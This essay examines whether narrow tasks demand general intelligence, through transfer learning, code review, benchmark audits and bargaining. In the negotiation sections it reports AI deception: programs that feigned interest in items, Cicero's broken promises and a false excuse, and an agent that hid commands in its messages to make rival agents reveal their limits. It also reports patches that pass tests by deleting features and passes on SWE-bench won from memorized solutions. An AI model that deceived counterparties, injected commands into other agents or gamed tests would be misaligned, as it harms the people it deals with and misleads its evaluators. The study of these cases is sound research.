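Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about machine learning, doubts that a narrow task can be AI-complete. In *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, undated working notes on his website Cognitive Medium, he imagined a program that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly. He was willing to grant that it understands mathematics deeply. But nobody could ask it a question or get it to prove a theorem, because it only translates.

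Nielsen made a similar point about vision. A perfect image classifier, which names what a picture shows, would not necessarily be able to segment the picture, or mark out the pixels that belong to each object. A program that segments still images may also fail on video, where he had seen objects jump in and out between frames. He summed up the problem as "interface matters".

His objection applies to the claim that solving an AI-complete task would yield a usable general intelligence, but not to the claim that a task requires broad knowledge or open-ended reasoning. He assumes in his own example that perfect translation might require a deep understanding of mathematics. The objection also doesn't affect Chow's definition, because that definition concerns the methods that produced the translator, not the translator itself.

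Nielsen thought that transfer learning, in which developers adapt a trained model to a new task, might make the understanding usable elsewhere, but that someone would have to demonstrate this for each new task. Researchers have since demonstrated it for several tasks, including his example of segmentation.

Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, further trained Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, on its original data with a small proportion of vision tasks mixed in. The model answers with pictures. If told to mark every skateboard in pure yellow, it produces an image from which ordinary software can read off the yellow pixels. On a standard set of street scenes, the adapted model scored 69.9 out of 100 for how well its regions overlapped with the correct ones, while SAM 3, a specialist segmentation model, scored 65.2. Neither had trained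 on that benchmark, and a specialist that had trained on it scored 84.2. The results suggest that much of the ability was already in the generator and "only needed to be unlocked", as Gabeur and colleagues put it, though they are the developer's own results.

A prompt is sometimes enough to get a model to do a task it was not trained for. Wiedemer and colleagues tested Google's video generator Veo 3 on a range of such tasks. With ten attempts at each maze, it solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor. On edge detection, its best of ten attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for a specialist model. A language model rewrites the prompts before Veo receives them and probably solved some of the tasks itself, such as Sudoku, but the researchers found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the image.

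Their results also support Nielsen's remark about interfaces. When they asked Veo to complete symmetrical patterns, their best prompt succeeded 40 percentage points more often than their worst on one set of patterns and 64 points more often on another. A model can therefore have an ability that goes unnoticed until someone finds a prompt that elicits it.

But neither generator is narrow in Nielsen's sense, because each had already learned from a huge variety of images or video and accepted written instructions before being given these new tasks. Systems trained on a single subject are a fairer test of his objection, and their results are mixed.

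Protein prediction is the best case for reuse. *BindCraft*, a method for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, uses AlphaFold 2 without retraining it. *Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning* explains that BindCraft adjusts the input sequence, rather than the network's internal parameters, until AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure with the desired properties. Its developers report that between 10% and 100% of their designed proteins bind to the target. According to *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, methods of this kind have so far outperformed generative models trained specifically for the task, though they need more computing power.

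BindCraft gets around the narrow interface by using calculations from inside the network, which users who can only submit sequences and receive structures don't see. So understanding that an interface hides from users may still be available to anyone who has a copy of the model. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes how researchers extracted new chess concepts from the internal workings of AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and used them to teach four leading grandmasters. All four improved on their earlier performance. The researchers got understanding out of a system that can't explain anything, although that understanding was still limited to chess.

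In other cases there may be less understanding to extract than the system's performance suggests. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned Newton's law to predict the orbits, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance between them, but its force predictions were poor. When they looked for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had access to the masses, positions and velocities.

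Nielsen imagined a system that understood its subject but could not apply that understanding elsewhere. The orbit predictor has a different problem, since it seems to have succeeded without the general law. Its success is therefore evidence that predicting these orbits did not require discovering Newton's law, even though a person might have done it that way.

Protein predictors also have gaps. *Beyond rigid docking* reports an experiment in which Masters and colleagues altered the parts of a protein that hold a small molecule in place. AlphaFold 3 still often put the molecule in nearly the same position. A model can evidently be useful for a related task without having learned the chemistry that a human expert would use for both.

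This evidence fits well with Nielsen's cautious claim that reuse has to be shown case by case. His broader conclusion that "no narrowly-scoped problem can be AI-complete" is harder to assess. If a problem is AI-complete only when a system that solves it can be adapted into a general intelligence, these adaptations don't refute him, because none of them turned a single-subject system into anything like one. But they give no reason to think a narrow output makes a task less demanding.

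His idea of understanding confined to a narrow system also fits fewer of the systems developers now build. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observed that developers typically make a model for one domain by fine-tuning a general model rather than training one from scratch. A document classifier built this way has a narrow output, but its underlying model may contain information about cooking and Roman history.

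Broad training can make a narrow skill easier to learn, which is one reason to start with a general model. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether 16 particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. None of the 40 networks trained on that task alone learned it within two billion examples. When they added four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 digits, 27 of 40 succeeded. The effect may not be common, since they called the task "fairly contrived" and pointed out that self-driving cars don't need to train on the broad collections of text that language models use.

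Removing the unwanted abilities afterwards is possible but unreliable. In a related experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate groups of tasks, then deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping one group's main task recoverable. A little retraining often brought back some ability at the other group's task too. The deletion removed the other skill much more thoroughly when extra training had first concentrated the wanted skill in fewer neurons.

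## Code review and patching as reasoning about unstated intent

In code review, a programmer reads another programmer's change before it takes effect and either approves it or asks for more work, usually with comments. The task looks narrow because the change may be only a few lines removed and a few added, and the decision can be nearly as short as a spam filter's, but those lines rarely contain enough to settle whether the change is right. The reviewer has to work out what the change is for, what the rest of the system assumes about the code it touches, and whether the people who maintain it later will understand it.

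### What reviewers look for and what they find

In *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied how programmers at Microsoft review code. They observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers, sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions into categories, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

The programmers' most popular reason for doing reviews was finding defects, which 44% ranked first. Another 39% put code improvement first, meaning changes that make working code more readable or consistent. But 29% of the review comments were about improvements and only 14% were about defects. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned errors of logic, such as a wrong condition, and just six concerned high-level problems.

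Bacchelli and Bird thought, based on what reviewers told them, that the low number did not just mean the code had few defects. Some admitted that in unfamiliar code they look for obvious bugs, and others complained that colleagues comment on formatting because it is easy. One senior developer had often seen reviewers discuss formatting and miss security problems.

Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. Programmers said that finding defects takes more understanding than anything else they want from a review, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer. One said that even a small change often requires reading "much more code than that being reviewed". When the written description wasn't enough, reviewers ran the code, emailed the author or, between 20% and 40% of the time, talked to someone in person.

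Those conversations leave no record in the review software, so anyone who judged the job by its written comments would think it narrower than it is. They are residual human work, like the advice that remote agents give to driverless cars. The study covers one company and is more than a decade old, but reviewers still need to know why someone made a change, whatever software they use.

### An empty list

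Suppose a function takes a customer number and returns a list of that customer's unpaid invoices. If the invoice database doesn't respond, the function raises an error, which stops the program that called it. Customers complain that their account page crashes during outages, so a programmer changes the function to return an empty list instead. Every existing test passes, and so does a new one that loads the page with the database switched off.

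A billing routine calls the same function every night. If the function returns an empty list, the routine treats the customer as owing nothing and sends a message confirming that the account is settled. Before the change, a database outage stopped the routine, and an engineer restarted it in the morning. Now the function returns an empty list during an outage, and the routine continues. If the database is unreachable while the routine processes 2% of 50,000 customers, 1,000 people will get a message saying they owe nothing, whatever their balance.

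The patch is wrong because of facts outside the changed lines. Almost identical code could have supplied suggested articles for a news site, where returning an empty list would have been a sensible way to handle an outage.

Some of these facts are in other code. If the billing routine is in the same codebase, a reviewer can find it by searching for the function's name and see how it treats an empty list. But the routine may belong to another team, or may receive the list through a second program that gives the list a different name. Other facts may not be in any code or document. Nobody designed the error as a safeguard for billing, so nobody wrote down that the engineers relied on it. The harm the messages do depends partly on whether the company can still collect a debt after telling the customer it is settled, which is a question for a lawyer.

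Reviewing even this small patch is open-ended, partly because the reviewer has to think about later programmers. Someone who sees this function in two years will naturally assume that an empty list means no unpaid invoices, and may write another program with the same fault.

### Rice's theorem and the test oracle problem

Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953, limits what any automatic reviewer can do. It applies to properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

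The proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can solve it. Suppose a checker could always detect the property "returns an empty list for customer 7". To find out whether some program P finishes, you could write a new program that runs P and then returns an empty list. The new program has the property if P finishes and lacks it if P runs forever, so the checker's answer would show whether P finishes. The same construction works for any property that a program running forever lacks. If such a program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.

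Rice's theorem has limited bearing on code review. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but programmers write only a tiny share of these and usually try to make them easy to follow. Human reviewers can't be right about every program either, as far as anyone knows, and they still do useful work. The theorem also assumes that someone has already stated the property to check. In the billing example, nobody had stated that an outage must not look like a settled account, so even a perfect checker would be no help until someone thought to check for that.

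Testing runs into this problem too. A test runs a program on some input and compares the result with the correct one, so somebody has to know what the correct result is. Software engineers call whatever supplies this judgement a test oracle. The test oracle problem is that there is often no mechanical way to get one. Software can generate millions of inputs and treat crashes as failures, because people rarely want a program to crash. It can't determine whether an empty list is the right response to an outage. It could compare the new version of the function with the old one and report that they behave differently when the database is down, but the programmer made the change so that they would differ.

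### Is programming AI-hard?

Yampolskiy defined the problem of programming as taking a description in ordinary language and producing code that satisfies all its "implicit and explicit requirements". He argued that this is AI-hard because a machine that could do it could also pass a Turing test. Each of the judge's remarks could be turned into an assignment to write a program that responds to it as an average person would. He did not call programming AI-complete, because some assignments, such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test", may be beyond people too.

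The proof uses assignments that hardly any employer would set, much as the earlier argument about contracts used clauses that nobody drafts. It also doesn't depend on implicit requirements, since the assignments explicitly require a humanlike reply. Yampolskiy argues that unstated requirements matter using the tic-tac-toe assignment, which has an unwritten time limit. That example is less formal than the proof but much closer to ordinary patches.

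Yampolskiy also wrote that no software could program outside strictly restricted domains. That is no longer true, so researchers can now check how often machine-written code meets requirements that people did not state.

### When the tests were the whole specification

Early automatic repair programs treated a set of tests as a complete specification. They generated many small changes to a faulty program and kept one that passed all the tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches reported for three of these systems. Most of the patches did not pass the tests, which earlier researchers had missed because of errors in how they checked them. The best-known system, GenProg, had been credited with repairing 55 of 105 bugs, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for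 only two.

Most of the patches were equivalent to deleting some of the program's functions. Qi and colleagues then built a system called Kali that could do nothing except delete, and it produced at least as many correct patches as each of the others. Deleting a feature is an easy way to stop it from failing, and the tests still pass if none of them uses the feature. These systems are far weaker than current ones, but any patch-writing program that people judge only by tests can pass them the same way.

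### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Language models can read both the code and the complaint that led to a repair, and SWE-bench has been the most widely used test of how well they do this. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem pairs an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects with tests from the change that fixed it. The model sees the issue and the old code but not the tests. Its patch must pass tests that failed before the fix without breaking others that already passed. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

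METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared such tests with human judgement. In the first study, *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large projects and passed the tests written by the projects' programmers 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects.

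Four of those 15 patches passed all the tests. One still did not do its main job correctly, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a patch acceptable, about a third of the time the original programmers spent on the whole task. The sample is very small, and both projects have unusually high standards.

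The second, larger study was METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026; PRs are pull requests, or proposed changes). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches.

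METR used that 68% as its standard, so a model scores 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its patches (34 ÷ 68). On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stressed that many of the rejections were for functional errors, which matter more here than complaints about style.

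The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that had already been accepted, which shows how loosely a correct patch is defined. On average, they rated those patches about 90% of the way to acceptable, so they mostly disagreed with the original reviewers about final details. A program that learned to predict one maintainer's decisions perfectly would still disagree with another maintainer.

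METR did not conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work in response to comments, and METR thought that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. In the 2025 study, METR also judged that the model had all the information it needed, because both projects discuss their work in public. It had often broken conventions that it could have looked up. Both studies are good evidence that a patch can pass the tests and still be unacceptable, but they don't show that writing an acceptable one takes human-level general intelligence.

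### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also be wrong in the other direction. OpenAI's experts examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that one of its models had not solved consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 of these problems (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the 500-problem benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original solution that a correct patch didn't need. One task was to make a program-diagramming tool show the types that programmers had declared. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct patch that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description had left out. For example, one original change had fixed three issues,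 but the description given to the models covered only one.

A model can still pass such tests if the answer was in its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added to the software around that version. Its solution matched what the original programmers had wanted, but it relied on training data that would not help with a new issue in a company's private code.

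OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It pointed out that the tests in a pull request check one particular change, and that the programmers involved have often agreed on what they want in long discussions.

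The audit also casts doubt on the top score. A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks passes about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Some tasks were broken because their tests were too lax, which makes passing easier, but the engineers listed this as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. By their count, the model passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault should have made passing harder. It may have memorized the original solutions, or inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code. Inferring them correctly would be a real skill, but we can't tell from the score which of the two happened.

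### Repairing security flaws

Security patches should be easier to check automatically than most code, because a flaw often comes with an input that crashes the program, and a patch that stops the crash meets at least one clear requirement. DARPA, the American military research agency, held a two-year competition for systems that find and repair such flaws without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

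According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers ran automatic checks and also examined the patches by hand after the competition, because a patch can be "plausible", meaning that it stops the attack and passes the tests, without being correct.

The clearest evidence of how often patches pass automatic checks but still contain errors comes from an experiment in *SoK*, an analysis of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). They ran two other patching programs on the same 63 flaws: Claude Code, a general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent that one of the teams had built. Automatic checks confirmed that each patched program still compiled, resisted the original attack and passed its tests. Two experts then read the patches and found errors in 20 of 53 cases for Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 for MultiRetrieval (46%).

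Several of these errors resemble the empty list. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, the agents often capped the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch protected an archive unpacker by rewriting the links inside archives, when it should only have checked that the links were safe. Another stopped a crash in image software but produced the wrong colours along edges. In Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, patches used the length that a packet declares for itself instead of the verified length. A reviewer would need to know how Wireshark handles packets to notice the mistake.

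Better checking reduced the number of incorrect patches but did not eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues counted 83.8% of the winning team's patches as correct, and 79.2% of the runner-up's. For two other teams the figure was below a third, mostly because of bursts of bad patches on one or two tasks. A fifth team, Shellphish, reached 100%, probably because of strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched. The more accurate systems tried several attacks on each patch, tested it with further random inputs, or had a language model criticise it. MultiRetrieval ran on a model from February 2025, so current agents may make fewer of these errors.

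### What narrow tools can settle

Some of a reviewer's work is bounded. A formatter applies fixed rules about spacing and line breaks, and once programmers agree on the rules, they have nothing left to discuss. A linter looks for patterns that often indicate mistakes, such as an unused variable. Bacchelli and Bird noted that tools could already enforce a team's conventions and find typos and unused code, and they recommended automating such work to give reviewers more time for subtle defects. In their sample, 55 of the 165 comments about improving code were about removing unnecessary or unused parts.

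A type checker checks that a program uses each kind of data only in permitted ways, so that it doesn't, for example, add a date to a list of invoices. By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide this correctly for every program, so a strict one rejects any program it can't show to be safe in this sense, including some that would have run well.

The type checker would have accepted the patch to the billing system, because an empty list is a valid list of invoices. But the company could have declared that the function returns either a list or the value "unavailable". A strict checker would then have rejected the billing routine until it handled both cases. That would probably have prevented the false messages, but only after a person had realised that an outage and a settled account need different treatment. The checker would still accept a routine that responds to "unavailable" by sending the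 message anyway.

In formal verification, programmers write a specification in mathematical language and prove that the program satisfies it for every possible input, whereas tests cover only a sample. Software can then check the proof. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only a method that works for all programs. The programmers need a proof for one program, which they can design to make the proof easier.

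A program can be proved to meet its specification even when the specification is wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For a list of numbers, those two requirements determine the output completely, and producing it is a bounded task.

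The billing function is harder to specify. If its specification requires an empty list whenever the database fails to respond, the faulty patch is provably correct, and 1,000 customers still get the wrong message. A better specification would also cover the billing routine, and would allow it to tell customers they owe nothing only if the database has confirmed this. Trying to prove the patch correct would then expose the fault. The company would still have to decide whether a disputed invoice counts as unpaid, and what should happen if a new invoice arrives between the check and the message.

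With a proof, someone therefore still has to judge whether the program does what people want, but can do so by checking the specification instead of the code. This can be well worth the effort, because a specification may be much shorter than the program. More people can also take part in the review, since billing staff can say whether a disputed invoice counts as unpaid even if they can't read the code.

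## Negotiation and the need to model an opponent

Someone bargaining over a price can only propose a figure, accept the other side's figure, or refuse it. These moves are as short as a code reviewer's decision, and choosing well among them also depends on what other people want. But programmers usually want a reviewer to know what their code is for, whereas a buyer who would pay £100 has good reason to hide this from the seller.

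### Choosing a price

Suppose a seller can make one offer, which the buyer must take or leave. The value of making it is:

expected gain = gain if accepted × probability of acceptance

A higher price increases the seller's gain from a sale but makes the buyer less likely to accept. Suppose a seller would rather keep his camera than sell it for less than £40. The camera is worth £100 to the buyer with probability p and £60 otherwise, and she will accept any price up to what it is worth to her. If the seller asks £60, she accepts in either case, and he gains £20. If he asks £100, she accepts only if the camera is worth £100 to her, so his expected gain is £60p. A price in between would be no more likely to be accepted than £100 and would bring in less money. He should therefore ask £100 when 60p is more than 20, or when p is more than one third.

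The arithmetic is a bounded task, but estimating p may not be. A shop that has sold a thousand of these cameras can estimate it from past sales. Someone selling a single camera has to rely on whatever clues turn up, such as the buyer having come across town in the rain or mentioned a wedding on Saturday. Nobody could list all such clues in advance. If they raise the seller's estimate of p from 0.3 to 0.4, his best price rises from £60 to £100.

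If the two can keep talking, the seller also needs to know what the buyer believes about him. Suppose the camera is worth £100 to her and she expects him to come down to £60 next week. If she values a gain next week at 90% of the same gain today, waiting is worth 0.9 × £40 = £36 to her, so she will pay at most £64 now. If she is sure he will never lower his price, she will pay up to £100. His offers also affect what she believes, since she may take a quick drop from £90 to £75 as a sign that he will go lower.

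Opponent modelling means estimating another party's aims, beliefs and limits in order to choose one's own moves. People do this with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and wishes to others and use these to predict their behaviour.

### The incentive to mislead

If the seller knows that the buyer values the camera at £100, the buyer pays £100. If she passes for a buyer who values it at £60, she pays £60 and saves £40. Saying that she values it at only £60 won't convince the seller, because both types of buyer would say so. She might instead complain about scratches, mention a cheaper camera elsewhere, or start to leave. The seller has to interpret this behaviour, knowing that the buyer has a reason to fake it.

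This can leave both of them worse off. If p is one half, the seller asks £100, because an expected gain of £30 is better than a certain £20. Half the time the camera is worth only £60 to the buyer and she doesn't buy it, although any price between £40 and £60 would have benefited them both.

In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under certain conditions, no bargaining procedure can avoid such losses. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single item. Each knows privately what the item is worth to them. The two values are independent of each other, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so a trade might benefit both sides or might not, and both sides care only about their average gain in money. No procedure can then meet all of these requirements:

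- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Neither side can gain by misrepresenting its value.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

The camera example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the buyer always values the camera more than the seller does. A fixed price of £60 would always lead to a sale. Suppose instead that each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100. The best possible procedure then produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least £25. Only 9/16 (about 56%) of the pairs who could gain from a trade make one, but these pairs have the most to gain, so the procedure still achieves 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible benefit.

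The theorem assumes that the values stay private, so it would not apply to a negotiator who could reliably work out the other side's value. This is one reason to want a good model of an opponent, and it also gives the opponent a reason to conceal its value.

### Programs that learned to feign interest

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs to bargain in English. Two parties had to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each party saw how many points the items were worth to itself, always 10 in total, but not what they were worth to the other. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

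The researchers collected 5,808 such conversations between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too easily. They improved it by having it practise against a fixed copy of the imitating network, with its own points as the reward. They also made it plan ahead by generating ten candidates for each message, simulating the rest of the conversation five times for each candidate, and sending the one with the highest average score. This resembles Deep Blue's search, with simulated replies in place of chess moves.

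The improved programs sometimes feigned interest in items worth nothing to them. In one conversation, two hats were worth five points each to the program, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When its human partner refused, it asked for just the hats and offered the rest, as if this were a concession. It scored 10 out of 10 and the person scored 6. The program arrived at this tactic by pursuing points. Nobody had trained or prompted it to deceive, and the people it learned from were generally honest.

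Lewis and colleagues remarked that deceit requires forming hypotheses about what the other party believes. Yet their program, which had no separate component for beliefs, could mislead someone just by predicting what its partner would say next and how the conversation would end.

The simulated partner was not enough to prepare the program to bargain well with people. Against the imitating network, the program with both improvements scored 8.3 on average to its opponent's 4.2, and they reached a deal 94.4% of the time. With people, it reached a deal only 57.2% of the time. It scored 8.0 in those deals but 4.6 overall, about the same as the imitating network's 4.7. People often chose to get nothing rather than give in to a partner who kept rephrasing the same demand. A better model of people would have included this reaction to stubbornness.

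### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program from Meta that played anonymously in 40 online games. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

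Cicero modelled its opponents explicitly. It started with a network trained on human games, which predicted each player's move from the board and the messages. It then adjusted this prediction by assuming that each player i tries to maximise

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, the probability of each possible move, and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies. uᵢ is how well the player can expect to do, τᵢ is the network's prediction of what a person would do, and D measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ. The larger λ is, the more Cicero's predictions follow how people usually behave rather than what would serve each player best. Cicero chose a good reply to the predicted moves and passed its plan to a language model, which wrote messages to match.

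Cicero's designers tried to prevent it from deceiving other players. According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, they wanted it to be honest because honesty is more common and more useful in high-level play. Cicero based its messages on the move it actually planned for the current turn. To link messages with plans, the designers used a model trained on situations in which players appeared to be telling the truth. Cicero could still withhold information, because a filter blocked messages that would harm its position, such as one that revealed an attack to the victim. Bakhtin and colleagues called the result "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

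In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argued that Cicero couldn't simply have changed its mind, since it had made the plan with Germany first. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and afterwards told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. In a question-and-answer session posted by the account MetaAI_Official, Andrew Goff, a member of Cicero's team, maintained that it only ever "lied" by accident.

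The two sides mean different things by deception, though the broken promise does England the same damage either way. Goff's remark is about how the program chose its messages. Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also judges Cicero by what it led others to accept, and counts it as deceptive while agreeing that its designers aimed for honesty.

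Cicero's design suggests how it could make false promises even when its plan was honest. Only its messages about the current turn reflected what it planned to do. A network that imitated people produced its stated intentions for later turns, so it could promise a move it had never planned. The filter for messages that contradicted its plans caught only 65% of them in a small test.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero broke its word in 24 games whose human players knew they might be facing a computer. Cicero won 20 of the games. It broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Even so, people marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and only 7.1% of one another's. The software used to detect broken commitments was wrong about half the time when it reported one,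 and it could not recognise a false offer of alliance. The commitment figures therefore suggest that Cicero broke specific promises less often than people did, but they can't show that it was honest.

The same study casts doubt on how much negotiation contributed to Cicero's success. People persuaded other people to change a planned move in 21.1% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for Cicero. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, being able to exchange meaningful messages instead of random ones gained a player at most about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), which is too little to distinguish from zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said that Cicero knows what moves to make but "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying", according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion,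 and AI* (2024). Cicero seems to have predicted its opponents' moves well enough to win without being very good at negotiating with them.

### Agents that bargain with other agents

Current language models can negotiate without special training, and companies have started using them to do so. Several recent experiments pit such agents against each other.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the results depended on the instructions. The agents negotiated about 120,000 times, over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in each one, while those with more dominant instructions claimed more.

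The agent that claimed the most for itself did so by manipulating its opponents, as its author had prompted it to. Commands hidden in its messages made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered less than its revealed limit, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" The agent therefore did not have to estimate the other side's limit. Its opponents rated it among the worst in the competition to deal with. The trick depends on a weakness of language models and would probably not work on a person.

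The best all-round agent prepared much more conventionally, following instructions to work out its own goals and walk-away price, and then to consider what the other side wanted and knew. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for value claimed, total value created and opponent satisfaction. That fits the idea that opponent modelling helps, but the instructions included so much else that the size of its contribution is unclear.

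Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy and sell products such as cars and electronics. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. Both were told to avoid revealing their figures, but they were not told to lie. Some buyers went over budget or paid more than the retail price, some sellers sold below cost, and some pairs kept bargaining without reaching a deal.

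Buyer agents with larger budgets also got smaller discounts on the same products, although they were told to get the lowest possible price. A shrewd buyer with a large budget pretends to have a smaller one, but these agents let their budgets influence how hard they bargained.

When selling, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's model did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model changed the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points.

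These models are old, and newer ones make fewer basic mistakes. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. Models in the weakest of three tiers accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and 0.0% among the companies' best models.

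A negotiator can avoid a contract that loses money without any insight into the other side, because ordinary software can calculate the profit before the negotiator accepts. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models. The agents' slowness to agree is better evidence of a strategic weakness. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution, and under the study's assumptions about the cost of delay this wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. They were this slow even though the instructions gave them the profit formulas and the probability of each level of demand. A person selling a camera has to work out the equivalent probabilities unaided. Liang and Xu did not tell the agents what strategy to use, and they measured profits and delay rather than honesty.

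A more capable model did not always get the better deal. When two OpenAI models negotiated, replacing the buyer with a weaker model reduced the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller against the other companies' best models, keeping only 27% of the gains.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Anthropic interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then let the agents negotiate without supervision. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets run only for research, Anthropic randomly gave some people a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and others its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences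 are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

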